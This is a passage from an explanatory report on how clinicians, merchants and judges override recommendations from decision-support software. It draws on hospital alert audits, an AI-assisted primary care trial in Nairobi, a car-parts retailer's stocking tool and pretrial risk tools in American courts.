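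A high rate of refusal does not prove that an alert has failed. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes an alert that suggested switching patients from intravenous drugs to tablets and prompted anyone who declined for a reason. It appeared 6,585 times over 22 months, and clinicians accepted it 23.2% of the time, about the same rate as in the NSAID trial. The most common reasons for declining were that the patient could not tolerate oral drugs or that an infection specialist had advised against the switch. Either reason would justify an override, and the software may have had data on neither. Clinicians also accepted the suggestion less often in intensive care (18.3%) than on general wards (25.5%), as one would expect if they were considering how ill each patient was.

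### The wider record on alerts

In one of several reviews of the evidence on alerts, Emily Powers and colleagues at Yale examined 32 articles on hard stops in 2018. Most of the studies found improvements, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops directly. Three favoured the hard stop, and the fourth, on renewing orders for patient restraints, found no difference. None of the studies compared how many patients were harmed under each type of stop.

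Some clinicians found ways around the blocks. At one hospital, they avoided a note template because it forced them to record the purpose of chemotherapy. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the level that triggered a block. Doctors who had to complete a pain assessment often took the fastest route through it, even when this left contradictory records. Such workarounds make a block look more successful than it is, because orders that never trigger it count as safe. They also make records less reliable for the next doctor.

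Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear while a clinician is prescribing, and 58 of them (84%) reported better prescribing. The proportion was 89% among studies that compared prescribing before and after an alert or tracked it over time, but 62% (8 of 13) among randomised trials. Prescribing often improves anyway, as it did in the control practices of the antibiotic trial, and without a control group researchers can easily credit an alert with that improvement.

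Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Bell and colleagues count the nearly hard stop in Philadelphia as a success for prescribing, but also record its unintended consequences for patients. If the ethics board had not insisted on monthly checks, the review would have recorded only the success. Most of the studies also fell short on quality. Among the randomised trials, for example, only two clearly concealed which group the next participant would join.

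Alerts have a weaker record when they are meant to stop clinicians from doing something. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a review from December 2025, covers 28 studies of alerts against practices such as needless tests, scans and antibiotics. Twelve of them (43%) reported favourable results. The two reviews selected and counted studies differently, so the gap between this figure and the other review's 84% is only suggestive.

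Most of these studies measured whether clinicians changed what they ordered, so neither percentage estimates how often alerts reduce the joint error rate. Only audits of overridden alerts can show how often the alerts were wrong.

### Alerts that interrupt more when the danger is greater

A trial in Kenya came much closer to measuring joint error. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers with three years of training and a year of supervised practice see patients of every age. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested the company's AI Consult tool in almost 40,000 visits. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews it in the background and returns a colour.

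The alerts are more intrusive when the model rates the problem as more serious. Green means no concern and shows only a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and shows a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red means a safety risk and opens a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. Even red is a soft stop, because the clinician can then leave everything as it was.

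In an earlier, simpler design, Penda's clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. When Penda began testing automatic alerts, too many turned red over missing patient history details that clinicians did not usually record, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

The timing of alerts also mattered. Penda first considered checking the record when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable retracting it. A late alert makes the AI's advice harder to accept, the opposite effect of override friction.

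From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The researchers then asked 108 physicians to look for errors in the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits, without telling them that the tool existed.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after active rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
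| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4%, perhaps by chance | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3%, perhaps by chance | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that, after the active rollout began, treatment errors fell from roughly 57% of visits to about 50%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. So the tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14, and most errors remained.

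Several things make the size of the benefit uncertain. The physicians judged written records, and a tool that reminds clinicians to fill in missing details could improve the records more than the care. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

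In the first month, the pop-ups barely changed what clinicians did. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the control group, where the software logged its alerts but hid them. Penda then started an active rollout. Respected colleagues coached the others, and training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Penda also sent clinicians their own rate of unresolved red alerts and showed them how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the control group.

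Clinicians could dismiss the pop-up as easily as before, but doing so now affected how they compared with colleagues, which gave them a reason outside the software not to override it. However, the rollout was not randomised, and Penda had also sped up the software during the first month because responses were arriving too late to be useful. The improvement therefore cannot be attributed entirely to the coaching and rankings.

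Ranking people by unresolved red alerts discourages good overrides as well as bad ones. Across both groups, physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last alert about the diagnosis was red, compared with 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. Red alerts were therefore informative, but in more than half of the visits where one about the diagnosis remained, the physicians found no diagnostic error, so many of those clinicians may have been right to leave it. By the end of the trial, at least a tenth of clinicians with the tool left no red alerts. Some of them may have been changing sound decisions to clear the alerts, although errors fell overall.

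Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first alert of any type was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Penda did not take the tool away afterwards so, unlike with the American clinicians who had been justifying antibiotic prescriptions, nobody knows whether these habits would have lasted without it.

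The trial compared AI Consult with no tool at all, so it cannot show how much the result depended on grading the alerts. A version that blocked red orders, or one that showed every concern in a side panel, might have done better or worse. The trial does show that an AI with graded alerts can lower the joint error rate in ordinary care when managers push clinicians to respond.

### Overrides at a car-parts retailer

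Most field trials on overriding come from medicine, although researchers have also run one in a Wisconsin court. In business, the cost of an override can be measured in profit. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car spare parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions about stock, such as which products to drop.

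The merchants' overrides significantly reduced profit overall. But when Kesavan and Kushwaha separated products by life-cycle stage, they found that merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A likely explanation is that a growing product's short sales history is a poor guide to its future sales, so a merchant who talks to local garages can add useful information. For a part that has sold for fifteen years, the tool already has most of the data it needs.

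This is the same pattern as in the earlier example of routine and unusual cases, but it is easier to act on because a retailer usually knows whether a product is new or old before anyone disagrees about it. If the retailer had looked only at the average, it would have abolished the overrides that were making it money. Instead, it could let merchants overrule the tool freely on growing products and require strong evidence on the rest.

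## Audits of the hospital alerts that clinicians override

The car-parts retailer found out where its merchants' overrides helped by sorting them by type of product. Hospitals can do something similar with prescribing alerts, because the software logs each warning and the clinician's response. In an audit, researchers sample overridden alerts from the log and write down what counts as a good reason to override each type. Pharmacists or doctors then read the patients' charts and judge whether each override was appropriate. Often two reviewers judge the same cases separately and discuss any differences. Some audits also check whether the patient came to harm.

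Appropriate overrides correspond roughly to corrective ones, and inappropriate overrides to detrimental ones, but the match is inexact because reviewers can only judge whether a decision was reasonable given what the chart contains. If a doctor told a patient to pause simvastatin but never wrote it down, reviewers would probably judge the override inappropriate.

### An audit in primary care

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) audited drug-interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The software blocked life-threatening combinations and showed minor ones without interrupting the clinician. The audit covered the level in between, where clinicians could override an alert by picking a reason from a list. Over three years the software produced 24,849 alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of them.

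The reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate. Most of the inappropriate ones put patients at risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. But the researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so the figure may not hold for other clinicians. Those 62 may override alerts carelessly, or their patients may trigger more irrelevant alerts than most.

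The charts also showed whether clinicians did what they said they would. The most common reason for overriding was "will monitor as recommended". Clinicians gave this reason for 121 of the appropriate overrides, but the monitoring took place in only 43 of those. Across all 338 appropriate overrides, clinicians carried out the desired action in 214. So only 43% of the 496 overrides were both judged appropriate and followed by the desired action.

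### How much the results vary

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of this kind. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. The table gives the lowest and highest figures from individual studies, some of which differ from the ranges in the review's summary.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
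|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Clinicians were usually right to override alerts about allergies and duplicate drugs. For other types of alert, how often they were right varied widely between hospitals and audits. The 0% for drug interactions comes from an intensive care study of overrides for which clinicians gave the reason "inaccurate warning". Without that study, the lowest figure for drug interactions is still 12%.

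That 12% and Slight and colleagues' 68.2% come from overlapping research teams, which both studied outpatient interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011. Differences in sampling and in what counted as a good reason to override probably explain much of the gap. Reviewers within a single study nearly always agreed, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies in the review (0 is agreement no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). But two reviewers who apply the same checklist can agree even if it is too strict or too lenient.

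### Harm after an override

Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides. In one intensive care audit that Poly and colleagues describe, definite or possible drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. This suggests that the reviewers' criteria identified the more dangerous decisions, but it does not prove that obeying the alerts would have prevented the injuries.

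Injuries after overridden alerts are uncommon. In *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, Wong, Amato and Seger (2017) started from more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care and identified seven adverse drug events.

Many injuries also follow overrides that the reviewers judged appropriate. In a study of dose alerts in the same review, 88.8% of overrides were appropriate, and injuries followed 1.3 of every 100 appropriate overrides and 5.0 of every 100 inappropriate ones. In 1,000 overrides, that is about 12 injuries after appropriate overrides and 6 after inappropriate ones. Preventing every inappropriate override would therefore have avoided at most a third of the injuries. The rest mostly came from giving risky drugs to patients who needed them.

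### Positive predictive value

Suppose clinicians place 1,000 orders, ten of which are dangerous. The software flags all ten, but also flags 90 safe orders. It classifies 91% of the orders correctly, yet only 10% of its alerts are right, a share called the positive predictive value. A clinician facing an alert needs this number, because the 900 orders that the software correctly let through triggered no alerts.

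Clinicians who override 90 of the 100 alerts may have made no mistakes or missed every dangerous order. In the table, accepting a false alert counts as a wrong decision.

| What clinicians do with the 100 alerts | Dangerous orders stopped | Overrides that were appropriate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heed exactly the ten that matter | 10 | 90 of 90 (100%) | 0 |
| Heed ten at random | 1 | 81 of 90 (90%) | 18 |
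| Heed ten that do not matter | 0 | 80 of 90 (89%) | 20 |
| Override everything | 0 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 10 |
| Obey everything | 10 | – | 90 |

The first three rows have the same override rate. In this example, 89% of overrides would be appropriate even if clinicians made the worst possible choice of which ten alerts to heed. Audits of overrides alone cannot rule out that choice, because they leave out the alerts that clinicians accepted.

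The primary care audit has the same gap. If 68.2% of all overrides in those practices were appropriate, about 4,760 were not. The positive predictive value would then be 19% if every accepted alert was wrong and 59% if every one was right.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, reviewed both kinds of response in a Seoul emergency department. The alerts appeared beside the order and needed no click. Three clinicians judged 382 alerts and could not decide whether the doctor's response was appropriate in six cases. They classified the other 376 as follows:

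| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient | 13 | 15 |
| Alert irrelevant | 8 | 340 |

Only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant, a positive predictive value of 7.3%. About 96% of the overrides were appropriate, but doctors also overrode more than half of the relevant alerts. They made 23 wrong decisions, compared with 28 if they had ignored every alert, so the software prevented about five errors on balance. This assumes that doctors would not otherwise have corrected the 13 orders for which they accepted a relevant alert.

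The study probably understates how useful the whole system was, because the researchers chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode and excluded drug interactions. The reviewers agreed with each other much less than those in the studies Poly and colleagues collected. Their kappa was 0.47 on whether alerts were relevant and 0.28 on whether doctors had responded well, so a few changed verdicts could erase the study's net benefit of five.

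The charts also showed that the log undercounted overrides. It had recorded only 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden, but in many other cases the doctor had cancelled the order and then placed it again within 48 hours. Counting these cases raised the number of overrides to 355. A hospital that relies on its log alone could greatly overestimate how often doctors follow its alerts.

A low positive predictive value can also mean that clinicians are already careful. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022) found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Many of the others were factually correct but concerned risks that the doctors were already managing.

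### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts without considering them, which people develop after seeing too many unimportant ones. It predictably develops when clinicians bear the burden of proof and the software is usually wrong. At the positive predictive value in Seoul, a doctor would have to consider about 14 alerts to find one that mattered. If each took 30 seconds to check, the doctor would spend seven minutes per useful warning, time that the designer who adds another rule to the software doesn't have to spend.

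Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals over two and a half years, of which clinicians overrode 95.2%. Four-fifths of the alerts warned of duplicate drugs, and a doctor could trigger several by ordering tablets of different strengths to make up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin. Inpatient orders triggered 323 alerts for every 100 drugs.

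Those hospitals required a reason for every override. The most common choice was "physician approved override", which records only that the override happened, and the second most common was "no overridden reason selected". Clinicians typed their own text in fewer than one case in 200, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". The form took clinicians time but set no standard for the reasons they gave.

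An organisation that judged overrides by what clinicians typed would misjudge many of them, because an override can be appropriate even when the entry is useless. Pharmacists judged 79.5% of 307 sampled overrides at the Saudi hospitals to be appropriate. In 80 of the overrides that Slight and colleagues reviewed at the Harvard practices, clinicians chose "other" and wrote nothing, but the patients' notes contained a possible reason for 70 of them.

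A high override rate does not prove fatigue either, because clinicians may have good reasons, like those Stanford's clinicians gave for keeping patients on intravenous drugs. A better test is whether clinicians respond differently to relevant and irrelevant alerts. In Seoul, they followed 46% of the relevant alerts and about 2% of the irrelevant ones. But the reviewers who judged the alerts could see what each doctor had done, which may have influenced their judgments.

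*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) shows less sign of such discrimination. In 2023, clinicians at a large hospital in Alabama received 101,492 drug allergy alerts and overrode 98.9% of them. They still overrode 98.5% of the alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis. Doctors there told the researchers that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless override reason, such as the default. Most of the alerts may have been false, but a doctor who responds this way is unlikely to notice a true one.

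### Grading alerts by severity

Graded alerts like those in the Nairobi clinics are called tiered alerts. In *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect interactions. Clinicians complied with 29% of the alerts at the centre that graded them by severity and 10% at the centre that showed them all in the same way.

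For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% with tiering and 34% without. The 100% does not measure persuasion, since those alerts were hard stops. The moderately severe alerts are a fairer comparison, and for those compliance was 29% with tiering and 10% without. Clinicians may pay more attention to a warning when the software does not present trivial ones in the same way. But the two centres may have differed in other respects, and the study did not check whether the clinicians who complied were right to do so.

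*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports the same gradient. A hospital's software stopped 97% of the prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level, 54% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. A hospital can evidently get almost any rate of compliance it wants by choosing the alert level, but the rate it should aim for depends on how often the alerts are right.

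An alert's severity label is a poor guide to whether prescribers should be able to override it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) examined 38,409 alerts that a teaching hospital classed as "very severe". Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, and when pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2%. The software checked for overlapping drugs across too wide a period and did not account for details such as the patient's heart-rhythm measurements. If the hospital had made these alerts hard stops, it would mostly have blocked acceptable orders.

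Poly and colleagues recommend hard stops for interaction, kidney and geriatric alerts where patients might be harmed. But they also report that in some hospitals more than 80% of the overrides of interaction and kidney alerts were appropriate, which is a reason for caution. A hard stop can deny patients a drug they need, as with the nearly hard stop in Philadelphia.

### Switching alerts off

In *Best Practices for Medication Alerts*, the American Medical Informatics Association advises hospitals to keep reviewing alerts that clinicians often override and to consider removing, editing or demoting those of low value. Some alerts malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to verify a patient's medicines that appeared whenever a doctor opened the task before the pharmacist had finished their part.

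A high override rate is a risky reason to remove an alert. In one audit that Poly and colleagues include, clinicians overrode 78% of kidney-related alerts, but only 29% of those overrides were appropriate. Removing those alerts because clinicians overrode them would have taken away warnings that were usually right.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to audit an alert that clinicians obey. For years, American software warned against giving cephalosporins, a group of antibiotics, to patients with a recorded penicillin allergy. Later research found little risk of a cross-reaction, and the alternative antibiotics often work less well or do more harm. Kaiser Permanente removed the warning in Southern California in December 2017 and kept it in Northern California. *Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use* (Macy, McCormick and colleagues,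 2021) compared the two regions using the records of 4.2 million patients.

Cephalosporins rose from 17.9% to 27.0% of the antibiotic courses given to patients with a penicillin allergy in the south, but only from 15.3% to 16.2% in the north. After the change, southern patients with a penicillin allergy received cephalosporins about as often as those without one. Macy and colleagues found no significant difference in anaphylaxis. The old warning had therefore been leading clinicians to follow bad advice on a large scale, and an audit of overrides would have missed every case.

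Zimmer, Zagari and colleagues (2026), in *Cephalosporin use and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts*, studied patients with more serious recorded allergies, mostly anaphylaxis. After three hospitals removed the alert, the share of these patients who received a cephalosporin rose from 27% to 67%, and none had an allergic reaction to it. The hospitals also updated their guidelines and trained staff, so removing the alert may not account for the whole rise. Only 78 patients received a cephalosporin after the change, so the true rate of reactions could be almost 4%.

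### Filters and learned models

A filter keeps the alert but hides it in cases where it is probably irrelevant. Masud and colleagues looked for such cases in the Alabama allergy alerts. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely.

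The auditors presumed that a patient who had received a drug had tolerated it, so a hospital would need to check for past reactions before using this filter. With the filter, about 30,000 alerts a year would still remain, and clinicians were already overriding 98.8% of those. The filter would help patients only if clinicians started to read the remaining alerts, and nobody has tested whether they would at the audited hospital.

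The hospital could instead prevent the false alert by correcting the allergy record. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) discusses software that suggests downgrading a recorded penicillin allergy after the patient has taken a related drug without trouble. It treats whether software may change the record as a question of governance as much as technology.

Another kind of filter learns from past overrides. According to VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024), researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center trained a model on two years of responses to alerts, and it accurately predicted which ones users would dismiss. They then turned its predictions into readable suggestions, such as not showing certain alerts for hospice patients. Human review of each suggestion is an important safeguard, because the alerts clinicians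 dismiss may include some they should heed. In Seoul, a filter that hid every alert the doctors overrode would have hidden 15 of the 28 relevant ones.

Most of the alerts in these audits came from fixed rules, which take little account of the individual patient. The audits are therefore weak evidence of how often a modern AI model would be wrong, or how clinicians would respond to one. Learned models can use far more of the patient's record. For example, *SmartAlert* (Liang, 2025) describes a system that predicts when a repeat laboratory test will show no change and warns against ordering it.

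Some early results favor learned systems over rule-based alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that a commercial learned system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules, and that its alerts were five times more clinically relevant. In a Boston study of the same product, the existing software would have missed 68% of the problems that the learned system flagged. Reviewers considered about 80% of a sample of its alerts clinically valid. A doctor who dismissed alerts of that quality unread would usually be making a mistake.

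Such results may not transfer to other hospitals. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies of AI methods for improving these alerts. The methods' positive predictive values ranged from 9% to 100%. Only two of the systems were in use in hospitals, and none of the studies had tested its model on outside data.

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) describes a system that combines fixed rules with a learned model. Reviewers found 86% of its alerts clinically useful at the first hospital. At a second hospital, 78% were relevant to the patient, but only 26% were useful. Blocking prescriptions based on these alerts would have been reasonable at the first hospital, but at the second it would have stopped mostly acceptable prescriptions. Each hospital therefore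 needs to audit a system's alerts on its own patients before making them hard to override.

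## Natural experiments with pretrial risk tools

When a judge overrides a risk score and keeps someone in jail, no record shows what that person would have done if released. An auditor therefore can't check the decision as they might check a doctor's override, by reading the patient's chart. But researchers can study court decisions through natural experiments, which use ordinary events in place of a randomised trial and are usually unavailable in hospitals. Cases often reach judges more or less at random, and legislatures change the rules on a fixed date.

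### From a score to a recommendation

A pretrial risk tool estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. Most of these tools are simple points systems. In 2011, Kentucky's tool added up points for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had missed court dates, had pending cases or had a verified local address. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 American counties use, relies on age and criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime.

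The tools' predictions are only moderately good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools. Given one person who would go on to miss court or be rearrested and one who would not, the tools gave the first person the higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Someone must also decide what judges should do at each score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, officials combined the PSA's scores into a recommendation. If both scores were 4 or lower and the violence flag was off, the tool recommended a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court. It recommended high cash bail for a score of 6 or a violence flag, and a smaller amount for everything in between.

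Such cut-offs are policy choices. Albright (2025) found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that Kentucky recommended release without money bail for about 90% of defendants, although judges had been granting it to only 32%. A cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched the judges' existing practice. A judge who overrides a recommendation may therefore agree with the prediction but not with where the state set the cut-off.

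### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 80 and detains 20. If 12 of the 80 miss court or are rearrested, we can see those 12 mistakes. The judge may also have detained people who would have come to court and not been rearrested, but the number of those mistakes could be anywhere from 0 to 20. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

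The researcher can't safely assume that the 20 detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. If the judge noticed something the score missed, such as a threat to a witness, the two groups might have behaved differently after release. Treating them as alike presupposes that the judge knew nothing useful beyond the score, which is what the researcher wanted to test.

Comparing judges with an algorithm shows almost nothing without an assumption about how detained people would have behaved if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) made the comparison for 62 bail judges without one. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0%, if every detained person would have got into trouble, to 98%, if all of them would have behaved well.

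### A recommendation that judges could override in two words

Kentucky's law took effect on 8 June 2011. Judges set bail over the phone, usually within a day of the arrest. A court officer described the case, and the judge decided in a few minutes. Before the law, the officer could mention the defendant's risk level but didn't have to. The law made this compulsory and added a recommendation against money bail for people at low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

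Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the calculation of risk levels did not change. High-risk defendants received no new recommendation, so they served as a comparison group. Relative to them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became about 50% more likely to be spared money bail. Albright also compared defendants just below 14 points with those just above, before and after the law, and found a rise of around 40%.

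Part of that rise could have come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time. To test this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The size of the change in decisions at that boundary before the law suggested that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a tool.

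If a recommendation only passed on a prediction, it should have had little effect on judges who already knew the prediction. Albright argues that it affected them because it reduced their liability. After June 2011, a judge whose released defendant committed a crime could say that the legislature had recommended release. Albright mentions similar behaviour in New York, where judges often said in court that the law had forced them to release people.

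The data fit this explanation but do not measure blame. Judges may also have felt that they ought to follow the legislature, or preferred not to give a reason, and either motive would have had the same effect on bail decisions. In any case, the burden of proof had moved to the judge who wanted money bail. Judges could meet that burden with two words, yet it still changed many decisions.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor at George Mason University, examined more than a million Kentucky cases to study how pretrial risk assessment affected judges' decisions. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points at first, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson writes in a summary reprinted in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017) that judges returned to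 their previous habits.

Stevenson also found that the law only slightly increased the number of people released before trial, presumably because many would have paid bail anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose too. Releasing more people nearly always leads to more missed court dates, so these increases do not show that judges had been right to demand money. If 100 extra people go free and 15 of them get into trouble, the other 85 have avoided a needless stay in jail. To find out whether judges or the tool choose better, a researcher has to compare them when they release the same number of people.

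### Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of the 80 get into trouble. If only 12 would have got into trouble had the 80 with the lowest risk scores been released instead, the judge chose worse than the tool. Leniency cannot explain the difference, because both released 80 people. The judge also needlessly detained four more people than the tool would have, since each extra person who got into trouble was released in place of someone who would have behaved.

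Angelova and colleagues made this comparison in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The tool recommended detention for 16% of defendants, and judges overrode it in 18% of all cases.

Judges had detained some people whom the tool would release, and the difficult part was estimating how those people would have behaved if released. The researchers relied on cases being assigned to judges almost at random. If one judge released nearly everyone below a given risk score, the behavior of that group should also show how other judges' defendants below that score would behave. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers drew a line through the results of stricter and more lenient judges and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this at different scores to cover each judge's release rate.

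At the judges' own release rates, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the tool. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this estimate is imprecise (standard error of 14 points). *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, gives the same 90% and 10% in its abstract and says that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The 2.4-point and 69% figures come from the 2023 working paper.

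The researchers divided the judges into a more skilled and a less skilled group to look for the source of the difference. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked alike on the facts the tool used. The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group using only those facts, and the two models performed almost identically. The more skilled judges did better than their model and the less skilled judges did worse than theirs, so the difference probably lay in how the judges used information the tool did not have.

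The less skilled judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave too little weight to court officers' warnings that a defendant posed a threat. They also overreacted to other people's crimes: after a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the skilled judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while less skilled judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

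Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict skill. Former police officers were less likely to be in the skilled group. A judge's results in the first half of the period predicted those in the second half fairly well, so the differences between judges were not just luck. However, the estimates are too noisy to grade most judges individually.

### Which assumptions could be wrong

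In the study, about 15.9% of released defendants got into trouble, but the researchers estimate that only 14.7% would have if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have got into trouble if released, which would mean that judges chose worse than chance. But if the 14.7% estimate were one standard error higher, at 15.7%, the implied rate for detained defendants would rise from 9% to almost 15%. The evidence that judges chose worse than chance is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they chose worse than the tool.

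The estimate also depends on how the researchers extended their line to a release rate of 100%. They tried several methods, the most cautious of which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate. Even if all the remaining defendants would have got into trouble, the assumption least favourable to the tool, at least 87% of judges did worse than it did. A critic would therefore need a reason to think that lenient judges' results are misleading in general, for instance because random assignment failed in some shifts. The researchers found no sign of such a failure in defendants' recorded characteristics.

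Money bail also makes judges' skill harder to measure, because the study counts people who could not pay as detained, so wealth helped decide who went free. Less skilled judges used money bail more often, and some of their apparent errors may reflect who could raise the money. Skilled judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If those measures prevented misconduct, some of their good results came from improving people's behaviour rather than from skill at overriding predictions about whom to release.

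Judges in this city also had unusually little information to add. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended. A judge who hears both sides may learn more that is not in the tool's data.

Finally, the comparison assumes that judges were trying to prevent misconduct. The law in this city required them to consider nothing else, but they may have cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and also weighted offences by their cost to society. The results were similar. Ashesh Rambachan's study of New York City, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, assumes less about judges' aims and finds that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a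 minimum, so it is consistent with the 90%, but it shows how much the larger figure depends on knowing what judges want.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

The best-controlled study of a pretrial tool supports the opposite conclusion. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a field trial in Dane County in which staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record.

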